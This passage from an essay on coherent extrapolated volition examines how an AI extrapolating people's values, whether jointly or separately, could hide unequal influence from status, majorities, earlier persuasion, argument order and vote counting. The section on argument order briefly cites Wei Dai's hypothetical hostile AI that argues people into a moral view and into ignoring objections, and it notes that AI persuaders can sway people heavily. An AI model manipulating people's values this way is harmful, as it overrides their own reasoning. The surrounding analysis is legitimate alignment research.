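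*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that hides the dissenter more fully. The junior sends an objection to the AI privately, and the AI rewords it and posts it as its own. Lee, Kim and colleagues warn that amplifying minority opinions without checking them could introduce new biases.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* tested this version on another 12 groups, and it backfired. Juniors felt less safe than without any AI, rating their safety at 3.17 compared with 4.25. Seniors found the AI easy to ignore, and juniors then had to watch the group dismiss an objection they knew was theirs. Across the whole study, about 80% of decisions matched what the seniors wanted. The study covers 24 groups, but the 12 with the ordinary devil's advocate appear to be the same ones from 2025, since the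 juniors' safety scores are identical, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

The juniors in these experiments were given their view in a role description and held it for about 20 minutes. Ines might care less about who gets the credit and more about whether anyone answers her point. Still, the seniors discounted the objections because of where they seemed to come from. If the extrapolator had an AI raise Ines's point so that no one knew it was hers, it would also hide her summer in the slaughterhouse, which is one of the main reasons to listen to her.

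### Neyman's remedies

Eric Neyman suggested several ways to let people explore widely without falling into traps, which are value systems that are bad and likely to convert anyone who considers them. One is to design the reflection process so that all ideas spread less easily, though he does not describe such a design. His three other suggestions are more specific.

The first approach is to screen arguments by how they work on the mind. Neyman's research institute studies how to tell from a neural network's internals whether it scored well by doing its job or by finding a trick. He imagines doing the same with a detailed simulation of a human brain. An argument would pass if the simulated person changed her mind because she followed it and it seemed sound to her. If it instead triggered something like a bug in her brain, the system would flag it before any real person heard it.

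Even an imperfect screen might help a lot. When Ines looked at 1,000 random value systems, a screen that caught nine in ten traps would have cut her chance of meeting a trap from 63% to about 10%. But if it also blocked half the good value systems, it would have cut her chance of seeing a good one from 86% to 63%.

Someone would also have to list the legitimate ways to change a mind. One reader of Neyman's memo doubted that anyone could write this list in advance, because there are too many such ways. Another reader proposed checking only whether a person could still be talked out of the new belief. That is easier to test, but it might block the firmest moral convictions along with beliefs that people have been trapped into. Marek's argument about the mice would pass both tests, since Ines understood it and a good reply could change her mind back.

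Neyman credits his second remedy to Will MacAskill. Suppose there are 100 promising designs for reflection and nobody knows which ones work. Humanity could use all of them in parallel, each in a different part of the universe. Even if 90 of them ended in traps, those who reached good values through the other ten might trade with the rest. If each side gave up what it cared about least, the good values might end up 90% satisfied everywhere.

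An extrapolator could do something similar on a small scale by running the friends' conversation 100 times without letting the versions influence one another. If Ines kept her objection in only ten of them, those ten versions could still bargain on behalf of farm animals with the other 90, which didn't much mind. The 90% figure is only an illustration and depends on the two sides wanting different things. A version that had come to enjoy cruelty might have nothing to trade except a promise to hold back, and accepting that trade would reward it for making threats.

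The third remedy uses zero-knowledge proofs, a method from cryptography for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you can prove to a color-blind friend that two balls have different colors without saying which is which. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls looked the same to you, your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million.

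In the same way, Marek might claim to have found a value system with a property that he and Ines both want, such as never permitting cruelty for fun. Ines might suspect that the claim is a trap to get her to look at the value system. With a proof of this kind, she could check the claim without learning the value system's contents.

This could help people decide whose values they can live alongside, but it would not help Ines choose her own, because it would give her no reasons to adopt the new view. A trap could have the property and still be terrible in other ways. The method also needs an exact mathematical description of both the value system and the property, which nobody can yet give for a moral outlook.

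### Comparing before and after

Keeping a record interferes with learning less than any other form of insulation because it doesn't restrict what anyone hears. But the record protects Ines only if somebody acts on it. The people who emerge from the conversation may see no reason to consult it, so the designer would have to decide in advance what the extrapolator should do when it finds a large change.

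A difference in how often members of each side switch would be one useful sign of unequal influence. Suppose 10 of 100 people hold the minority view, and 30% of each side changes its mind. Three people would leave the minority and 27 would join it, bringing it to 34. A minority this small can therefore shrink only if its members switch at a much higher rate than the majority's. That could happen because its case is weak or because its members are outnumbered.

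The extrapolator could find out which by restoring the ten from the record and having them talk with ten members of the majority instead of ninety. If they keep their view, they probably changed their minds the first time because they were outnumbered. If they change their minds again, that explanation is less likely, though the ten opponents might still include someone like Marek.

The record would also show who resisted persuasion. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this information to make a group's estimates more accurate. Someone who resists persuasion on a factual question may know something the others don't, but giving her extra weight on a moral question could just reward stubbornness.

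### Who gets the protection

Insulating only the people who need it can lead everyone else to adopt their views. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, if Ines alone has a lasting pull toward her starting view, everyone eventually ends up holding that view, even if the pull is slight and even though they all admire Joan. The others keep adjusting to Ines, and she always returns part of the way to where she began.

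Wang and colleagues give a milder example. Five people trust one another equally, and one disagrees with the other four. With ordinary attachment to their views, repeated discussion brings them to the plain average, so the dissenter has a fifth of the influence. In another version, anyone whose view is too far from the result of the latest vote refuses to move in the next discussion. The dissenter's share then rises to five-sevenths because, although she refuses only once, the others move most of the way to her view during that discussion.

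So protecting one side can give it control, and everyone would want to be on the protected side. Somebody would have to decide who counts as a minority. The Korean experiments define a minority by number and opinion, and deliberately leave out race, gender and ethnicity. Ines qualifies by that definition, but so does someone who thinks the rich should be allowed to hunt the poor. A definition based on mistreatment would exclude that person, but it would require the designer to make a moral judgment before the reflection began. It could also exclude Ines, since the animals are the ones mistreated in her case.

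Giving everyone the same insulation avoids this choice. All 100 people could have years alone before they meet, the same pull toward their starting views and a record that nobody can erase. The cruel man would be as well protected as Ines, and the aggregation rule would have to handle his values. Marek would have as many years alone as Ines, and he might use them to practice persuasion.

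## Whether idealizing people separately removes unequal influence or hides it

Marek could practice persuasion for years and gain no influence from it if he never talked to anyone. Idealizing people separately therefore insulates them from each other's persuasion as completely as a designer could. Whether it also makes their influence equal depends on what each person brings to the process, what they encounter during it, and how the AI counts their conclusions.

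### The case for reflecting alone

Most of the persuasive advantages that experimenters have measured depend on people interacting. A lone dissenter won't fall silent in front of three opponents if she never faces them. Joan can't do most of the talking, and Marek can't find the weak premise in Ines's case before she has finished stating it. The ninety people who oppose a ban on animal farming can't repeat an argument ninety times to someone they never meet. A designer who separates people doesn't need to regulate speaking time or check whether anyone listened.

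Separate reflection also leaves disagreement where an aggregation rule can take account of it, and the friends can still choose to reflect together later.

Mistakes by the extrapolator would also do less damage. Suppose it records Joan's view as 100 when it is 70, on the 100-point scale where higher numbers mean giving cheap food more priority over animal welfare. If the three friends reflect separately and count equally, their average is 10 points too high. In DeGroot's model of repeated averaging, where Joan has an influence weight of two-thirds, it is 20 points too high. All three friends would then end up with the same error, so comparing their views wouldn't expose it.

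### Persuasion before the procedure starts

Other people have already influenced everyone's views before the procedure begins. Suppose again that Joan starts at 100 and Ines and Marek at 0, and that they trust one another as much as before. They talk over dinner before the AI separates them. For simplicity, suppose each of them keeps the view they hold at that point and the AI takes an unweighted average.

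If they had never talked, the average would be 33.3. Full joint reflection raises it to 66.7, and the excess of 33.3 points comes from Joan's extra influence. The table shows how much of that excess remains when the AI separates them after a few rounds of ordinary talk.

| Rounds of talk before separation | Joan | Ines and Marek | Average | Share of the excess that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
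| 0 | 100 | 0 | 33.3 | 0% |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 53.3 | 60% |
| 2 | 72 | 56 | 61.3 | 84% |
| 3 | 68.8 | 62.4 | 64.5 | 94% |
| 5 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 99% |

After two rounds, separating the friends keeps 84% of the excess. Each friend's final view counts for exactly a third, but by then Joan's starting view makes up 72% of her own final view and 56% of each of the others', so its influence weight is 61%.

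Separation has moved Joan's influence earlier and hidden it. An inspector would see three people in separate rooms at 72, 56 and 56, and might even take the small gap between them as a sign that they had reached similar conclusions independently.

To uncover the influence, the extrapolator would need to know the history. If it knew exactly how much the friends had trusted one another, it could reverse the averaging and recover their starting views. But the gap between the friends shrinks by 60% in each round, so reversing the averaging magnifies any error in measuring that gap. After two rounds, an error of 1 point in the measured gap becomes an error of 6.25 points in the original one. After ten rounds, a gap of 100 points has shrunk to about 0.01, and no one could measure moral views that finely.

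The extrapolator also has no obvious place to stop. Real people have had many more than two rounds, with parents, teachers and friends. If the extrapolator kept going back, it would reach a child who had never heard of either side.

### Whether reflection could undo it

A defender of separate reflection can answer that once Ines learned how Joan had persuaded her at the dinner table, she might return to her earlier view.

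In a case Yudkowsky describes, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people. The AI examines the history of Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and is rationalizing. It then works out what Fred would want if he hated Steve less, and finds that he would be horrified at his earlier self. An extrapolator could treat admiration the same way. It might find that Ines moved toward Joan's view because she admired her and thought of reasons only later, and then work out what Ines would have concluded if a stranger had made the same remarks.

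Two more checks come from the discussion below the forum post *CEV*, which proposed combining people's wishes before extrapolating them. They concern desires that seem to protect themselves, such as an addict's desire for heroin. One check is whether an earlier version of the person would want the desire removed. The other is whether the person, hardly changed except for losing the desire, would agree that the loss was an improvement. The extrapolator could apply both checks to Joan's effect on Ines.

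These checks would also undo some good influences. Suppose a man grew up despising foreigners, but a friend talked him out of it. Both checks would treat the friend's influence as harmful, because the man's earlier self would have wanted it removed, and without it he would despise foreigners again and be glad of it.

Correction can even increase inequality if some people correct themselves more than others. Suppose Joan decides that Ines and Marek moved her only because she is fond of them, and goes back to 100. Ines and Marek never notice how far she moved them, and stay at 56. The average is then 70.7, higher than the result of full joint reflection.

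People may not notice because much of what they absorb from others never takes the form of an argument. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that people follow norms they can't put precisely into words, such as how close to stand when talking to someone. They may not know why they follow or enforce these norms. Ideas about which animals are food and which are pets may work partly this way. Ines couldn't tell the extrapolator where she got such an idea, so it would have to look for the source itself.

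If it looked, and removed everything she had received from other people, she would lose her language, her idea of cruelty, and probably the sympathy that made the slaughterhouse horrify her. Leibo and colleagues prefer to understand a person as a participant in a community first and a reasoner second. If they are right, there may be no recognizable Ines left once the community's influence is removed. Yudkowsky's point that infants need others in order to grow into adults we would recognize supports the same conclusion.

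The extrapolator therefore has to keep some past influences and discard others. Joan and Ines would probably disagree about which of Ines's childhood lessons to keep, since the choice could determine what Ines thinks about farming.

Some writers on CEV have suggested idealizing the same person from several points in her life and letting the resulting versions vote and trade with one another, which avoids choosing one moment as the start. Versions of Ines from before she met Joan would then have a say, though perhaps a small one. If there were one version for each year from age 20 to 39, and the two women met when Ines was 22, only two of the 20 versions would come from before the friendship.

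### People who can't be extrapolated alone

Some people might not want to be idealized separately, or might not make sense when considered alone. Thomas Cederborg, who found the flaw in the random-dictator version of CEV, had argued that individuals and groups are completely different types of things, so an AI that does what humanity wants could be terrible for the humans in it. In an online discussion with Cederborg, another commenter thought the two were harder to separate. The commenter argued that an AI trying to extrapolate them in isolation would stop with something like a programmer's import error, because their friends would be missing. The commenter could not know what to want without deliberating with the people they meant to live among. Those people have friends too, so the AI would end up having to include everyone on Earth.

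Cederborg partly agreed. He would not be surprised if it were impossible to extrapolate the commenter reasonably without information about other humans. But he thought his distinction still held, and he illustrated it with the commenter's own comparison between people in a group and cells in a body. An AI that did what a person wanted might upload her mind and let every cell in her body die, so serving a person need not be good for her cells. The commenter replied that they treasured their cells and would bet any amount against that outcome. Cederborg admitted he had misjudged how the commenter felt, but he still thought that the fate of someone's cells depended on facts about that person and could not be settled by definition.

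His concession suggests a compromise, because people can learn about one another without trying to persuade one another. The extrapolator could tell Ines that Joan exists, what Joan cares about and what she would lose under a ban, without letting Joan argue for anything. Joan would still have some influence, since the students in Zurich moved toward one another's estimates after seeing only numbers.

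The other commenter also wanted more than information. They expected any answer they reached alone to clash with the values of people they cared about, and they wanted to avoid that. If the three friends all feel this way, the extrapolator can't finish extrapolating any one of them first, because each friend's answer depends on the others' answers.

Suppose each friend wants half of their final view to come from what they would think alone, and half from the group's final views, weighted by trust. If Joan would reach 100 alone and the others 0, only one set of final views gives everyone what they want. It is the same set the Friedkin–Johnsen model gave when everyone put half weight on their starting view, with an average of 45.8. More than a third of Joan's extra influence has therefore returned, even though the friends haven't talked to each other.

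Ines might also ask to talk to Joan. The extrapolator would override one of Ines's wishes if it refused, but it can grant the request with a simulated Joan while the Joan it is idealizing stays in her own room. Suppose Ines and Marek each have one such conversation and move halfway from 0 to Joan's position of 100. They finish at 50 and Joan stays at 100, so the average is 66.7, the same as under full joint reflection.

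Idealizing Joan, Ines and Marek separately has made the influence more one-sided. In a shared conversation, Joan would have moved toward the others as well. If Ines and Marek keep returning to a simulated Joan who never changes her mind, they will approach 100, and the real Joan will never hear their objections.

In these cases, people idealized separately are influenced by what they know or imagine about others instead of by those others directly. This influence need not be hidden, because the extrapolator can record whom people ask for and what they learn. It could then repeat Ines's reflection with a stranger making Joan's points. If Ines changes her views just as much, the points persuaded her, but if she hardly changes them, Joan's status was mostly responsible. The extrapolator couldn't run this check as easily on the Joan whom Ines imagines, who might still comment on everything Ines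 thinks.

Reflecting alone can also hide wishes that people would carry out only together. Leibo and colleagues note that people can change what counts as appropriate behavior among strangers only by acting together. Each of the friends might be happy to stop serving meat to guests if everyone else stopped too. An extrapolator that considered the three friends separately, and took other people's habits as fixed, would conclude that they all want to keep serving it. A good extrapolator would have to record what each person would want if others changed too.

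### Wanting to be like Joan

CEV also asks what people would wish if they were more the people they wished they were. Ines wishes she were more like Joan, who stays calm in emergencies and isn't sentimental. If the extrapolator grants this wish, a calmer Ines may give less weight to the horror she felt in the slaughterhouse, and her objection to farming could weaken even though nobody has argued against it.

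In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has an ideal of this kind. His remote people believe in celestial beings of pure energy, and he hopes to become one and hate nobody. The AI expects this wish to grow stronger even after Fred learns that the beings are a myth, which would benefit Steve. But Fred presumably got the ideal from someone, and that person helped determine his idealized values without taking part in the extrapolation.

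Yudkowsky observes that someone's uncertainty about what kind of person to be can affect hundreds or millions of their other decisions. An admired person who influences that choice may therefore influence all the rest. If Dai is right that morality is in large part a status game, many people's ideals will come from whoever had high status around them.

When Joan and Ines are idealized separately, Joan's status influences Ines through Ines's picture of her own better self instead of through Joan's remarks. This also hides the influence unusually well, because the change follows from a wish that Ines sincerely holds. She wouldn't complain about the influence, and it wouldn't appear in a record of her conversations.

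Idealizing people separately can also preserve Joan's influence on Ines after Joan has changed. Suppose Joan, reflecting alone, gives up her belief that animals barely feel pain. Ines would see the person she most admires admit a mistake if they reflected together, but if she reflects alone, she may go on modeling herself on Joan as she was at the start.

An extrapolator shouldn't ignore such wishes, since people often become braver or kinder by trying to resemble someone. It could describe Joan's calmness to an imagined Ines who had never met Joan, or describe the same trait in someone Ines dislikes. If she still wants it, she probably values calmness itself. The extrapolator could also tell her that becoming calmer in this way would make her care less about cows, and she might reconsider.

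### The order of the arguments

People who reflect separately all hear arguments from the extrapolator instead of from one another. The extrapolator has to present those arguments in some order, and the order may affect what they conclude.

In 2008, in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's views on ethics, a commenter named Marcello objected to treating our present values as an approximation to those we would hold after hearing every argument. He saw no reason to expect that even one person would arrive at a single set of values. The arguments a person came to trust could depend on the order in which they heard them or on their mood at the time, and their answer to a moral dilemma might depend on whether they had just had coffee. Marcello asked what an AI should do if a person who considered everything could settle on several different sets of values, or never settle on any.

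Wei Dai took up the objection by imagining a hostile AI that found an argument for adopting some moral view and then ignoring everything said against it. Yudkowsky asked whether the views people end up with might at least form clusters. Dai replied that a cluster could be morally irrelevant, because human minds weren't designed to hear all possible moral arguments. The view that people would reach under most orderings of those arguments might be an accident, and might look horrifying to us now.

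Even when people are idealized separately, the order in which they hear arguments creates unequal influence, because everyone has the same extrapolator. Suppose 35 people in 100 would favor a ban on animal farming whichever side they heard first, 35 would favor welfare standards, and the other 30 would side with whichever case they heard first. Standards win by 65 to 35 if the extrapolator always presents the case for standards first, and the ban wins by the same margin if it always presents the case for a ban first.

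In ordinary life, some of those 30 people would meet one side first and some the other, so the effect would partly cancel out. If one extrapolator uses the same order for everyone, the effect adds up. Separation therefore takes persuasive power away from people like Marek and gives it to whoever designs the sequence. It also hides that power, because 65 people who have never met seem to have reached the same view independently. Experiments on AI persuaders suggest that an extrapolator could influence people a lot even if everything it told them were true.

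Learning about the problem may help Ines correct small effects. Some people think it would make the problem disappear, because most people wouldn't like their values to depend on the order of a reading list and would keep thinking until they found values that didn't. But Ines has heard the arguments in only one order, and she may feel that she would have reached her conclusion anyway. She could also settle on different stable values depending on where she began.

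A reply below the forum post *CEV* proposes a way to avoid much of the arguing. If a religious fundamentalist is wrong about the world, the AI could work out what he would choose if he expected the same consequences from each action as the AI does, rather than model his angry response to being told that God doesn't exist. There would then be no sequence of arguments about facts, so none could gain an advantage by coming first. But the reply leaves open how much weight the AI should give to what people decide in words and how much to their urges. Ines and Joan could expect the same consequences from a ban and still disagree about whether the ban is worth those consequences.

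Others answer that an AI should act only where people's wishes cohere. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to stop guessing when an extrapolation became too chaotic. The AI would leave the matter pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. But one run per person can't reveal chaos. If the extrapolator uses only one order, it gets only one answer from Ines, and that answer looks firm.

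Another reply is to accept that there may be many end points. A thousand copies of one thoughtful person, living together comfortably and debating what the AI should do, might reach a different decision each time someone ran the experiment. A defender of CEV could be content with a random draw from these decisions, because nearly all of them might still be far better than a disaster. This is a fair answer to the fear that CEV would produce nothing worth having. It doesn't show that influence was equal, although a random draw at least doesn't deliberately favor anyone.

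A designer could also extrapolate people less far. Yudkowsky uses "distance" partly to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. If the distance is short, Ines would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it, so an extrapolator could do little to mislead her. But a short extrapolation also leaves most of Joan's influence at dinner in place. A longer one is more likely to undo that influence, but also more likely to replace it with the extrapolator's own.

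Repeating the reflection with the arguments in different orders would reveal much of the problem. Twenty arguments can come in about 2.4 billion billion orders, but the extrapolator could try just 1,000 random ones and estimate how often Ines ends up favoring a ban, usually to within about three percentage points. If she favors it 98% of the time, the order hardly affects her conclusion. At 55%, the AI shouldn't treat either conclusion as simply hers.

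Random order isn't always neutral. If the extrapolator lists the case for standards as nine short arguments and the case for a ban as one long one, an argument for standards will come first nine times out of ten. Shuffling also can't add an argument that the extrapolator never thought of or decided to leave out. A second extrapolator, built by other people from other materials, would be a better check for missing arguments.

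### Counting the answers

After everyone has finished reflecting separately, the AI still has to combine the results, and the number of people holding each view matters again. Ninety people who want no rules outvote ten who want a ban, however carefully the ten reflected.

This influence now operates in the vote instead of the reflection. A published count would show it, since the count would include the ten votes for a ban. The extrapolator could also recount the same answers under several rules. If a ban loses by majority vote but wins when votes are weighted by strength of feeling, the choice of rule determined the outcome.

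Even when nobody persuades anyone, the totals also depend on whom the AI includes. Baum calls this the question of standing and observes that about a quarter of all people are under 15. Suppose that 25 of the 100 people are children, and that six of the ten supporters of a ban are among them. If the AI leaves children out, as elections do, support for a ban falls from 10% to about 5% (4 of 75). Baum adds that an AI that gives standing only to people alive today could neglect future generations, who might vastly outnumber them.

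A commenter on the *CEV* post proposed a way to keep a group from gaining power by multiplying. The AI would give each group resources partly according to what that group knows about itself, and would discount anything that many other groups also know. A perfect copy of someone would add nothing until its experiences began to differ. This would address Baum's worry about software that copies itself to win votes. It would do little for Ines, because the ninety are different people with their own experiences.

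Replacing voting with bargaining can bring back unequal influence in another form. Under the random-dictator version of CEV, a few people who want to harm everyone else can demand enormous concessions. Separate reflection might not make such people rare. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg argues that the wish to see heretics suffer forever keeps recurring in history, and that people who hold it may sincerely be trying to do good. Others expect that most such wishes would disappear if people knew more.

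In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg's remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. A fanatic's wish to punish Ines refers to Ines, so she would have a say in whether the AI adopts it. The rule could also protect the minority in Yudkowsky's example, where a selfish 80% might vote to make the other 20% grow up selfish, because that wish refers to the 20%.

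It would give Ines less help with farming. Joan's wish for cheap food refers to poor families, and the wish to keep slaughtering cows refers to cows. If only people take part, the cows have no influence over preferences that refer to them, and Ines has no special claim to speak for them.

### Running both procedures and comparing

A designer who can't decide between joint and separate reflection could run both from the same starting point. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that a CEV might survey many possible starting definitions and check whether one stands out as best.

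The designer would have to compare people's views as well as outcomes. In the original story, the farming rules came out the same both ways, so the designer would have discovered that Ines had dropped her objection only by looking at each friend's views.

To help explain the change, the extrapolator could repeat the joint reflection with Joan's profession hidden, with an able advocate for Ines, or with equal numbers on both sides. These three changes give eight possible runs, including one with none of them. If Ines keeps her objection in all four runs with equal numbers and loses it in the other four, the size of the majority is the likely cause. Running all eight would help show whether the causes depend on one another. For example, Joan's status might matter only when Ines has no advocate.

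A difference between the two procedures wouldn't by itself prove unfairness, since Marek may have shown Ines a real mistake. That explanation becomes more plausible if she changes her mind in every version of the conversation, including those with an advocate and equal numbers.

Agreement between the procedures wouldn't prove fairness either. In the dinner example, if the friends have never talked, separate reflection gives an average of 33.3 and joint reflection gives 66.7, so comparing them makes the problem obvious. If they have talked for two rounds, the figures are 61.3 and 66.7. After five rounds they are 66.3 and 66.7, because Joan has already influenced her friends almost as much as she would in joint reflection, and a designer might conclude that it makes no difference whether people reflect together.

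Other kinds of influence could also affect both results alike. Ines wants to resemble Joan even when she reflects alone. The extrapolator may present the same argument first both times, and the aggregation rule may favor the same majority. The comparison mainly detects how people influence one another during joint reflection, which is the kind of influence that separate reflection removes best. To detect more, the extrapolator would also have to vary the starting point and the arguments, for example by idealizing Ines as she was the day before she met Joan.

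When the results differ, somebody has to decide which to follow. Asking Ines may not help, since she may approve of whichever procedure she has been through. Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each consistent by its own standards. Baum makes a similar point about the wisdom of crowds. It would be circular to use a crowd's views to show that those views produce better results. The designer therefore needs a standard of fair influence that doesn't come from either procedure.

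A cautious designer might have the AI act only where the two procedures agree. That would limit the damage from a bad conversation and from leaving people too much alone. But it would favor people who are content with the status quo. If the procedures disagree about animal farming and the AI therefore sets no rules, Joan gets what she wanted before anyone began to reflect.
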